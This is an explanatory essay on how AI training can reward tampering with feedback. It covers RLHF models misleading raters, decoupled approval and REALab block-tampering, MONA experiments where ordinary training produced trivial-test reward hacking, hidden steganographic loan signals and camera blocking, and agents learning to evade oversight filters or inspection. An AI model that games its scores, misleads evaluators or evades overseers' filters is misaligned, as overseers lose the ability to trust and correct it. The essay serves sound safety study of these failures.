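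Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they left out part of the passage again but kept their other changes, the model did little better than guessing, but its accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, but it can't fully explain why accuracy fell in the original experiment.

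Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the study with human judges. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a milder fault. They said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the result there. They published a reply from the original authors, who say that popular training software often truncates text and that real judges don't have time to check long documents either.

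The reply has a point about the judges, since people often rate work they can't check, as the engineer who has never heard of the survey does. But a setup in which the model can't find the right answer either is harder to defend, because honest work then can't score better. The human results still show that a model can learn from single ratings to get people to accept wrong answers, but they aren't good evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The models were also small even for 2024.

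A newer study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), compared models before and after RLHF on four kinds of misleading language. In a shopping task, the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than four in five, and all four kinds of misleading language became more common. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, by 4.1%. These changes are fairly small, but they fit with the single-reply experiments by Williams and colleagues and by El and Zou, in which models also learned to say harmful or false things that pleased simulated audiences.

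### Letting raters see what happened

If raters misjudge advice because they can't tell how it will turn out, one remedy is to show them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make this case for using information about outcomes. A person who rates advice on the spot is partly rating a forecast, and the advice itself has shaped that forecast. In slightly simplified notation, let $U(s)$ be how well things go for the user if the true state of the world is $s$ and the user acts on what the chatbot has told them. An immediate rating approximates

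$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is what the rater believes after the conversation. A chatbot can raise this number by making $b$ too optimistic. Liang and colleagues replace $b$ with $P$, the prediction of a separate model that hasn't seen the conversation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

$P$ may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make it more wrong by exaggerating. The conversation still matters because it affects what the user decides to do.

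In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who can't see the features of three products. The shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. With ordinary training, a simulated shopper rates the conversation as soon as it ends. With hindsight training, the shopper rates it only after deciding what to buy and learning whether the product meets the requirement. A larger language model plays the shopper and simulates the outcome. Buying nothing is worth 0, an unsuitable product −1, and a suitable product up to 1, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable one.

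When the chatbot learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value to shoppers fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot that learned from hindsight ratings correctly said that none of them had it, and both satisfaction and real value rose over its training.

Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Right after the conversation, people rated them almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The average value to the user was −0.16 with immediate training and 0.43 with hindsight training. The regret rates, measured by whether buyers chose to return the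 product, were 64% and 23%. The people in this study were real, but the chatbots' replies came from a prepared set.

This is strong evidence that outcome information can expose advice that only sounded good. But the outcome was a fact about a product, which the chatbot couldn't change. Outcomes are less helpful when the advice can influence them. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues where users tried something harmful and enjoyed it, showing them the outcome would only have confirmed their good opinion of the chatbot. The bridge report falls between these cases, because the engineer can eventually compare the cost estimate with the real cost, but whether the council adopts the report depends partly on how persuasive it is.

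The experiments with immediate ratings cover raters who can't check the answer, and the hindsight experiment covers short conversations in which a reliable fact later settles the question. Neither tests a system that can gradually influence both the outcome and the person judging it. Liang and colleagues say their simple simulations may not be enough for long processes with several stages.

### Separating the scored action from the one carried out

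Even an overseer with perfect judgement can end up giving the wrong feedback if an action interferes with the score, as the half-point edit to the shared spreadsheet does. Uesato and colleagues analyse such cases with a simple model. Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the overseer's true approval of action $a$ in state $s$. Carrying out the action leads to a new state $s'$, and the score that reaches the training algorithm is $\delta(s,a) + c_{s'}$, where $c_{s'}$ is the corruption in the new state. Ordinary approval training with a one-step horizon then favors

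$$\arg\max_a \big(\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'} \mid s,a]\big)$$

Suppose the assistant can either draft the next section, which deserves a score of 0.9, or tidy the spreadsheet and slip in the half-point edit, which deserves 0.6. Tidying scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so training teaches the assistant to tidy, even though the engineer correctly judged both actions.

One solution is for the assistant to propose each action and wait for a score before doing anything. The action then can't affect its own score, but an overseer has to be available at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. The assistant carries out one action, $a$, while the overseer scores another, $k$, drawn independently from the same policy, and training uses the score only to adjust the probability of $k$.

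Say the assistant currently chooses drafting and tidying equally often. Whichever action the engineer scores, there is a 50% chance that the assistant has just tidied the spreadsheet, in which case the score is half a point too high. On average, drafting gets 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 and tidying gets 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. Both averages are too high by the same amount, so the difference between them is still 0.3 and training shifts the assistant towards drafting.

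The general proof takes only a few lines. Training changes the system in proportion to the observed score times the direction that makes $k$ more likely, and the average change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The corruption $c_{s'}$ depends on the action carried out, which the system drew independently of $k$. The average therefore splits into

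$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The remaining part is the change that training would make if approval were uncorrupted. In ordinary training, $a$ and $k$ are the same action, so the corruption depends on $k$ and the average doesn't split this way.

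The corruption cancels only on average. Sometimes the assistant tidies the spreadsheet just as the engineer scores tidying, and that update reinforces tidying. Inflated scores for drafting offset this over many steps. Uesato and colleagues also give a version for Q-learning, which needs an extra correction because the overseer scores some actions more often than others. Without the correction, the agent can still end up tampering.

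### When persuasion breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score whichever action the overseer is rating. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if corruption could replace every score with the same number, no method could learn from the scores. But Uesato and colleagues say this one is too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score specifically when the overseer is asked about that same action.

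Persuasion often works like this. Suppose that instead of tidying the spreadsheet, the assistant can send the engineer a memo arguing that memos like this one are very valuable. The memo deserves 0.6. An engineer who has just read one gives memos an extra 0.5, but her opinion of drafting stays at 0.9. If the assistant sends a memo with probability $p$, the average scores are:

- drafting: $0.9$
- memo: $0.6 + 0.5p$

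Training favors drafting as long as $p$ is below 0.6, so rare memos become rarer. Above 0.6, it favors the memos, and they become more common. Decoupling therefore still gives some protection against persuasion that starts out rare. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may still work more generally if self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely enough at each step, but they leave the proof to future work.

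Decoupling gives no protection if reading the proposed action is enough to mislead the overseer. It addresses how carrying out an action affects the score, and assumes that the overseer can accurately judge a description of the action. To score a slanted summary, the engineer has to read it, even if the assistant never sends it to anyone else. If she doesn't know about the missing survey, her mistake is already part of $\delta(s,k)$, which the method treats as correct. Christiano described this problem, and it is also how the wrong answers in the study by Wen and colleagues got past their judges.

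### The door experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent can physically tamper with its feedback. The distance between two movable blocks represents the score, so the agent can change the score by pushing a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent can open the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

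The overseer in this experiment was a neural network, not a human. It had already learned the task from the true rewards, and it scored each action by how much reward it predicted would follow. Nothing in its scoring was meant to detect or punish tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the blocks ever showed a score more than 10 points away from the true one.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
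|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Plain approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Plain approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline: true rewards, no way to tamper with them | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its tampering in 6% of episodes was presumably accidental. The agent trained using decoupled approval with policy gradients, the method derived above, tampered no more often and earned nearly as much. The Q-learning version tampered in 12% of episodes, possibly because its correction works less well with neural networks.

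Most of the improvement came with the switch from standard training to plain approval, before decoupling. That switch shortened the horizon to one step, but it also gave the agent expert advice on every action, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The agents' behaviour suggests that the horizon mattered, because agents with plain approval tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples but didn't go out of their way to find the blocks. The comparison between plain and decoupled approval is cleaner, because the two methods differed only in how the action to score was chosen. Each figure is an average over just two training runs, but tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs for every method except standard training, where they varied by 20.

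Penalising tampering can teach an agent to evade detection. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering and penalised the standard agent whenever the network flagged it. The network worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the standard agent learned to tamper in ways the network missed, and ended up tampering in 84% of episodes. The researchers still think detectors are useful alongside decoupling, where an agent gains nothing from tampering that a detector misses.

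These results are encouraging for tampering of the spreadsheet kind. They don't cover persuasion, because the simulated overseer had no beliefs for the agent to change and already knew how good each action was. Decoupling would also make a human overseer's job harder. She has to score an action that the system usually doesn't carry out, so she often can't wait for the actual results, which would help her spot bad advice. She could look at simulated results instead, and Farquhar and colleagues have tested approval computed that way.

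## Can an agent plan ahead without being rewarded for results?

An agent with a one-step horizon will do groundwork only if its overseer gives it credit for that work before the results come in. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a training method on this idea, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Training reinforces each action using only that action's own score (the myopic part), which includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later (the non-myopic part). An agent trained this way can learn to plan ahead, but mainly in ways the overseer expects to work.

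### Where the foresight comes from

In each state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action

$$\arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\Big)$$

where $r$ is the reward for a step and $T$ is the last step. The foresight is in the sum. Training finds out by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why they do.

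One-step training drops the sum:

$$\arg\max_a \; r(s_i,a)$$

This objective doesn't account for later consequences, so training doesn't reward the policy for setting anything up. The policy may still behave coherently over many steps, much as a language model trained to predict one token at a time can write a sensible paragraph.

MONA puts the foresight back as a second score:

$$\arg\max_a \big(r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

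Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval.

Suppose the engineer reviews reports with a checklist she keeps in a shared folder. The assistant can write a paragraph, search the archive, or reword the checklist so that it no longer covers corrosion.

| Action | Reward now | Rewards that would follow | Her approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a paragraph | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
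| Search the archive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reword the checklist | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Ordinary training with $\gamma = 1$ counts the immediate reward and the rewards that would follow, so it favors rewording the checklist. One-step training counts only the immediate reward, so it favors the paragraph. MONA counts the immediate reward and her approval, so it favors the archive search, which scores 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the paragraph and 0 for the checklist.

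The engineer only has to judge the new checklist less useful than the search, which she can do without working out what the checklist would hide. David Lindner, one of the method's designers, makes this argument in an interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. He says that the steps that set up a hack tend to look strange for the task, and that an overseer who merely finds a step strange will probably score it below a sensible one.

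Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA's policy is optimal, even though the agent looks only one step ahead, if the approval reward $r^A$ equals the total reward that the best possible policy would go on to earn. If $r^A$ equals what a weaker expert would go on to earn, MONA does at least as well as that expert. It can do better because it compares every available action by what the expert would go on to earn afterward, while an imitator just copies the expert's choice.

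### What MONA removes, and what it leaves

According to the paper's Theorem 3.1, an agent under ordinary training has a control incentive, when it chooses an action, over the current step's state and reward and all later states and rewards in the episode. A MONA agent has a control incentive only over the current step's state, immediate reward and approval.

The proof follows the same reasoning as the causal influence diagram for the bridge summaries, extended to any number of steps.

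A MONA agent is still rewarded for approval, so it has an incentive to make the engineer overrate the step she is judging, as Christiano's critics feared. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to solve this. They hope to replace the hard problem of detecting a trick spread over many steps with the easier problem of judging one step.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a MONA agent carrying out a longer hack. If the first move of the hack happens to score well on its own, the agent may make that move and later be able to exploit it. Farquhar and colleagues consider stumbling on a hack much less dangerous than optimising for one. That seems right, but it is a judgement about what hacks are like in practice, and they can't prove it. A longer horizon doesn't always produce a better long-term plan either. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points in total,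 while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes a different path and earns −91.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

In the most informative experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved short Python problems by first writing ten tests based on the problem description and then writing the code. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The code's score counted ten times as much as the tests' score. Both training methods used the same scores.

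Neither score directly measured whether the code solved the problem, so the researchers checked that with separate, better tests. The model could already solve such problems, so they first had to make it worse by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this instruction probably affected how the model explored and learned.

The researchers trained ten models with ordinary training and ten with MONA. The ordinary models scored higher during training but worse on the separate tests. After about 500 training steps, one ordinary model that had to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. A MONA model given the same problem called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary models typically submitted code that returned a constant.

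A hint of the problem appeared earlier, when both kinds of model still wrote reasonable code. On a task to capitalise the first and last letter of every word, an ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string, while a MONA model also tested whole sentences.

Filan raised a good objection to this experiment. A trivial test is still correct, so a score for correctness should reward ten trivial tests as much as ten thorough ones, and one-step training wouldn't favor the thorough ones. Lindner replied that with such a score, the result would depend on what the model already tended to write. He thinks the scoring model probably gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions covered only validity and correctness. The team didn't test a score that measured correctness alone. Lindner considers the imperfect scorer realistic, since a human reviewer would also find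 ten identical tests odd.

That defence is fair, but it means the result applies more narrowly. The overseer's slight preference for good groundwork was apparently enough for MONA, but it was too weak to stop the model from exploiting the later score under ordinary training. Without that preference, MONA would remove the reward for writing trivial tests but give the model no reason to write better ones.

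MONA also doesn't address a shortcut that the model can take entirely within the second step, which is to write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. This happened occasionally, more often with ordinary training, and the length penalty was meant to discourage it.

In another experiment, the same model summarized loan applications while being monitored, then made decisions from the summaries. Over five runs of each method, models given ordinary training learned to pass hidden information from the summary to the decision, while those trained with MONA did not.

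The last experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world that allows longer plans. An agent on a 4×4 grid earns a point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The overseer's approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended.

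Farquhar and colleagues calculated what an agent would do with each horizon, from one step up to the whole episode. With a one-step horizon it didn't learn to block the camera, and blocking became more common as the horizon grew. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good results without hacking. When they made the camera harder to block, requiring up to three boxes, the agent could safely use a longer horizon. This has limited practical use because a developer usually won't know how many steps an undiscovered hack would take.

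They then trained neural networks, with ten runs for each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data that DeepMind released:

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% |

Heath took these numbers from the original runs, so they confirm what DeepMind found but don't replicate it. Heath also tried approval from learned models in short pilot runs, where the agents didn't hack but mostly failed at the task.

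Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA scored so well because its agents never tried blocking the camera, in which case the experiment would be weak evidence about incentives. They started from a network that always hacked. MONA trained the hacking away and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it needed from scratch. So it can remove a hack that an agent already knows, at least when the approval is as good as it was here.

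### Why approval needs a short horizon

When Farquhar and colleagues left approval out of the grid world, the agent could solve the task only with a longer horizon, which makes hacking possible. Approval alone isn't enough either. In the programming experiment, ordinary training used the same judgement of the tests, and the model still exploited the later score.

Adding up approval over many steps also creates a problem, because approval measures how useful an action is for reaching a further goal. If the engineer gives 0.5 for every promising archive search and training adds up the scores, the assistant may get the highest total by searching for as long as it can and never finishing the report.

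*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly this can go in an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which is worth 0 points. From there it can try to reach a means, which loses it 1 point per step, and each try succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. From the means it can move to the end, which is worth $M$ points and then returns it to the common state. The agent can only rarely reach the end, but it can stay at the means indefinitely.

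Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state for each visit to the means and the end, so its average reward per step is

$$\frac{-1 + 100}{102} \approx 0.97$$

Now suppose the designer gives the means 5 points instead of −1, because it leads somewhere good. An agent that moves on averages $(5 + 100)/102 \approx 1.03$ per step, but an agent that stays at the means gets 5 on every step. Long-horizon training therefore teaches the agent to stay there forever. By the original scoring, it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

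A one-step learner would avoid this trap even if its approval for reaching the means were very high. Relative to the common state, the long-term value of being at the end is about 99 in this example, and that of being at the means is about 97. If approval equals the value of the state that an action leads to, moving on scores 99 and staying scores 97, so one-step training favors moving on. Long-horizon training on the same values favors staying, because staying collects 97 on every step, while moving on averages about 2.

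Marklund and colleagues show that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can cause the same mistake, even if the designer isn't careless. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream because she cares about her health, a system that ignores her reasons may conclude that she likes vegetables. When people compare single steps and consider what they expect to follow, the standard method learns the long-term value of each state and treats it as a reward. In the three-state example, an agent trained on that reward stays in the state that is only a means. The proofs of severe failure cover only this example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to mix means and ends in messier ways.

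### Six ways to produce approval

MONA's protection depends heavily on how the overseer arrives at her approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, roughly from the safest to the least safe. In the bridge example they would look like this:

1. The engineer predicts how she would finish the report herself and approves of actions that would help her do it. This is one of the safest methods, but it limits the assistant to plans that she could carry out.
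2. She predicts how useful an action will be if the assistant carries on with the work, without seeing what it does next. People can often judge a plan that they couldn't have made, so this allows more. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases, and it is the method that their main experiments with language models imitate.
3. She asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market. The market might notice that a reworded checklist will lead to high scores and forecast those scores correctly, without telling her that the assistant is cheating.
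4. She finishes the report herself, in a simulation or in reality, and bases her approval on the result. This prevents hacks that she would be very unlikely to complete, but the assistant could still nudge her into completing one unawares.
5. The assistant finishes the report in a simulation, and she scores the result. If the simulation is perfect, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary training. If it isn't, the assistant at least can't learn to exploit anything that the simulation leaves out.
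6. The assistant finishes the report in reality, and she calculates approval from the rewards exactly as ordinary training would. MONA then is ordinary training.

The more the approval depends on actual results, the more the agent gains from influencing those results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task using a frozen model, meaning one that had stopped learning. The model read each summary and made a decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary.

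This is related to decoupled approval, and it stops the agent from coordinating with its later self. But the agent could still influence the frozen model. It learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model based its decisions on that tone. The multi-step hack returned even though the agent was still learning with a one-step horizon. Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover this set-up because it assumes that approval doesn't depend on what happens after the action.

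For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues are wary of the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues used to improve shopping advice. They think that, for very capable systems, it will be safer to base approval on foresight and to use other methods against tricks that fit into a single step.

### Can a forecast be manipulated?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had already made a case against myopic training in 2020. He argued that it makes the overseer's job much harder without any clear benefit for safety, partly because any approval score is equivalent to some ordinary reward. If $A(s,a)$ is the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, and the action leads to state $s'$, the equivalent reward is

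$$R(s,a,s') = A(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} A(s',a')$$

The reward $R$ is the approval $A$ for the current action minus the discounted value of the highest approval available at the next step. If the agent keeps taking the action with the highest approval, each subtraction cancels the approval at the following step, and the discounted rewards add up to $A(s,a)$. Long-horizon training on $R$ therefore favors the same actions as one-step training on $A$. Working out an action's long-term consequences would help an agent score well in both cases, so Ngo saw no reason to expect myopic training to produce myopic thinking.

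The algebra is correct, and Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, agreed with the point about thinking. But as Ngo acknowledged, the equivalence fails if the agent can influence the training process. If it can raise its own scores at certain later steps, long-horizon training teaches it to seek out those steps, while one-step training doesn't systematically do so. The equivalence also depends on the subtraction in the formula. A developer who only adds up approval over many steps is not training on $R$, and may get the agent that stays at the means forever.

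Ngo also doubted that agents would often tamper with their training by accident, because finding and editing the training code should be difficult. That may be true, but the programming experiment, in which ten easy tests were enough to weaken a later check, suggests that an agent can do this without touching the code.

Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to answer. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer scores each paragraph by how much she thinks it will help the book become a bestseller. To judge the first paragraph, she has to imagine the rest of the book. If the agent is planning to include propaganda in favor of AI, she may imagine the propaganda well enough to be persuaded, or she may conclude that such a book will sell. Either way, she approves of the first paragraph, and training reinforces a plan that covers the whole novel. Filan raised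 this objection with Lindner, describing it as the possibility that we can be "reward hacked in our heads".

Ngo argued that if the overseer's forecast were too vague to include the propaganda, it would also be too vague to train a very capable agent. For example, an overseer who can't foresee which bolts a rocket will need can't reward the agent for making the right ones months in advance.

Shah defended myopic training by arguing that mistakes are less dangerous in it. A small error in an ordinary reward can make a catastrophic plan score highest, but an overseer who makes small errors in her approval would still disapprove if she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo answered that to train a capable agent, the overseer would have to judge actions by their predicted results, and so would make much the same errors as someone who rewards results. Shah thought she might not have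 to if she had enough help from AI to be more capable than the agent, because she could then recognise a good step in other ways. They more or less agreed that they differed mainly on this question of whether the overseer would have to rely on predicted results.

MONA's results strengthen Shah's position for overseers who forecast roughly as people do. The scorers in the programming experiment didn't know in detail how a hack would unfold, and needed only a vague sense of good work. Ngo's argument applies more to the prediction market on MONA's list, whose forecasts are so good that they include the gains from cheating. No experiment here tests an overseer who predicts the agent's later actions in that much detail, though the most ambitious tasks may require one.

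### What does the work in process-based supervision?

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discussed a version by Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, and tried to identify which part of these proposals makes them safer. In Byrnes's example, an AI system works on a cheaper laser sensor for cars. It repeatedly thinks, prints out what it proposes to do, and then does it. Auditors score a random sample of the printouts in detail, and developers train the system on those scores.

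The appeal is that people can read what the system is doing, though Byrnes argues that this is mostly a hope, because a readable printout may not reflect the thinking that led to it. In Karnofsky's version, the system could brainstorm for five hours without anyone being able to follow its thinking, as long as it had no internet access or contact with people during that time.

Byrnes's main requirement is that no training signal passes back through a period in which the system's actions had real effects. Each update adjusts only the thinking since the last step and treats everything before that as fixed. He compares the system to an employee who believes, every time she writes an email, that the world will end just before she presses Send, and that her boss will then judge her on that one email. She writes whatever her boss would think best for the project, but she has no interest of her own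 in what happens after she sends it.

This blocks one way training could make a system dangerous. Under ordinary training, a system might happen to gain some money or influence, score better because of it, and gradually learn to seek more. Byrnes agrees that process-based supervision solves this problem, but he expects it to train the system to manipulate its auditors. The printouts would explain why each step is a good idea, and over time the explanations would become more elaborate and eventually misleading, especially where auditors couldn't check them. He considers this much less serious than manipulating people into helping the system escape.

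Byrnes nevertheless saw little use for the method, because he expected it to make systems much less capable and because a system that brainstorms for hours could still develop long-term goals of its own. Farquhar and colleagues partly address the second concern by advising developers to use steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable damage. Five hours of hidden thinking would almost certainly be too long a step for a very capable system. But they say that such a system may need very short steps, and that nobody knows how short.

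### Selection after training

Byrnes's condition can fail even if every training update satisfies it. Suppose a developer trains 40 assistants with a one-step horizon and keeps the one whose reports receive the best final ratings. By chance, some will slant their summaries more than others. In the earlier example, a slanted summary earned 9.8 points in total, compared with 6 for an honest one. The developer will therefore tend to keep an assistant that slants its summaries, even though no update rewarded slanting for its later effects.

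Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this effect with very simple learners. Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point on the next move. An agent with a one-step horizon should therefore defect. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it is a sign that the agent is giving up reward now to improve its position later, which one-step training is supposed to prevent.

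When Krueger and colleagues trained agents individually with a basic policy gradient method, the agents almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The outer loop favored agents that had improved their own situation, even though each agent's training ignored later rewards.

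This can also happen without an outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning with a one-step horizon cooperated about 80–90% of the time. An agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly compares cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −0.5. It then credits its current cooperation with a benefit that came from its previous move. Setting the discount rate to zero therefore doesn't always make learning myopic in practice.

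Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves the agents between copies of the environment so that when one agent improves its situation, another gets the benefit. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most cases, although with ten agents and very frequent selection it still occurred up to 20% of the time.

In a more complicated simulation of news recommendations, the outer loop made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further, and context swapping didn't prevent this. The simulation was built so that recommendations would always change users to some extent, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real news site. But it suggests that developers who want the benefits of a one-step horizon should also be careful about choosing between trained systems by their results. They could instead compare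 the systems on approval, using the same kind of foresight that MONA uses in training.

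## What does an agent learn about an overseer who overrides its actions?

An overseer who can override an agent's actions doesn't have to rely on scores alone. But training continues after an override, so the agent may learn from the override too. For example, if a safety filter stops an assistant from emailing a draft to the local newspaper, the assistant would ideally learn to stop sending drafts to newspapers. It might instead learn nothing, learn to send drafts when the filter is off, or learn to word the email so that it gets past the filter.

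Langlois and Everitt showed that the outcome depends partly on which action the training algorithm uses when it estimates the value of the next step.

### Chosen and executed policies

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that whatever action the policy chooses is the action that happens. Langlois and Everitt add an override rule, written $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$. This is the probability that action $a$ happens in state $s$ when the system has policy $\pi$. There are then two policies to keep apart:

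- The chosen policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability that the system picks action $a$.
- The executed policy, $\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, is the probability that $a$ actually happens.

Suppose the assistant would send the draft 60% of the time, save it 30% and ask the engineer 10%. A filter blocks sending and leaves the other two actions in proportion to their original probabilities. The executed policy saves the draft 75% of the time and asks the engineer 25%.

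The override rule can depend on the whole policy, including what the system would do in other states, so it can represent an engineer who tests the assistant on a practice task before letting it do the real one, or who inspects its neural network. The rule also covers accidents, such as damage to a robot's motor.

### What each training method assumes

Three of the methods in the paper keep a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, which estimates the return that follows. When executing $a$ in state $s$ produces reward $r$ and new state $s'$, they all update the entry in the same way:

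$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment. The methods differ only in how they choose the next action, $a'$. Q-learning uses whichever action has the highest estimate in $s'$. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, normally uses the action the agent takes next, but this is ambiguous when an overseer can intervene. One version of Sarsa draws $a'$ from the chosen policy $\pi$, and the other uses the executed action, drawn from $\dot\pi$.

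The remaining method keeps no such table. It tries out whole policies and looks for the one with the highest total reward:

$$\arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

Evolution strategies work like this. They resemble the outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, except that evolution strategies train only by selecting on results.

Without overrides, all of these objectives lead to an optimal policy. With overrides, they lead to policies that suit different worlds:

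| Method | Next action used in the update | World that the trained policy suits |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising total reward | None, only totals count | The actual one, with every override |
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | One without overrides |
| Sarsa with chosen actions | Drawn from the chosen policy | One without overrides |
| Sarsa with executed actions | Drawn from the executed policy | One with overrides of later actions but not the current one |

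The proof for Q-learning is short because the override rule doesn't appear in its update. The update credits the reward to the action that was executed, and it looks for the best next action among all actions, including those the overseer would block. Overrides affect how often the algorithm visits each entry in its table, but not the value that entry converges to.

Sarsa with executed actions accounts for overrides when it estimates future rewards. But when choosing its current action, it picks the one with the highest estimate, as if that action were certain to go ahead.

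These are implicit assumptions, not beliefs. Nothing in a Q-learning agent's table represents an overseer or the claim that nobody will intervene.

Sarsa with chosen actions ignores overrides even though it is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following. This is a counterexample to earlier researchers' suspicion that the important distinction was between on-policy methods and off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which learn about a different policy from the one they follow.

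Sarsa with executed actions may also have no stable solution, so that whatever policy the agent follows, it has a reason to switch to another. In an example from the paper's appendix, the agent can stop and collect 2 points, or continue, which collects 1 point and presents the same choice again, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If its policy is to always continue, an override forces it into a third option that loses 2 points and ends the episode. An agent that usually stops would do better to continue, which is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. But once it always continues, the override applies at the next step, and continuing is worth only $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$, less than the 2 points for stopping.

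### Two ways to avoid an override

An agent that loses reward when someone overrides it can seek out situations with less oversight. The assistant might wait for the weekend, when the filter is off, or disable the filter in advance. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an "adversarial state incentive". The agent can also shape its own policy to avoid triggering the override, for instance by choosing an action the filter will accept, or by having a network that looks harmless when someone inspects it. They call the incentive to do that an "adversarial policy incentive".

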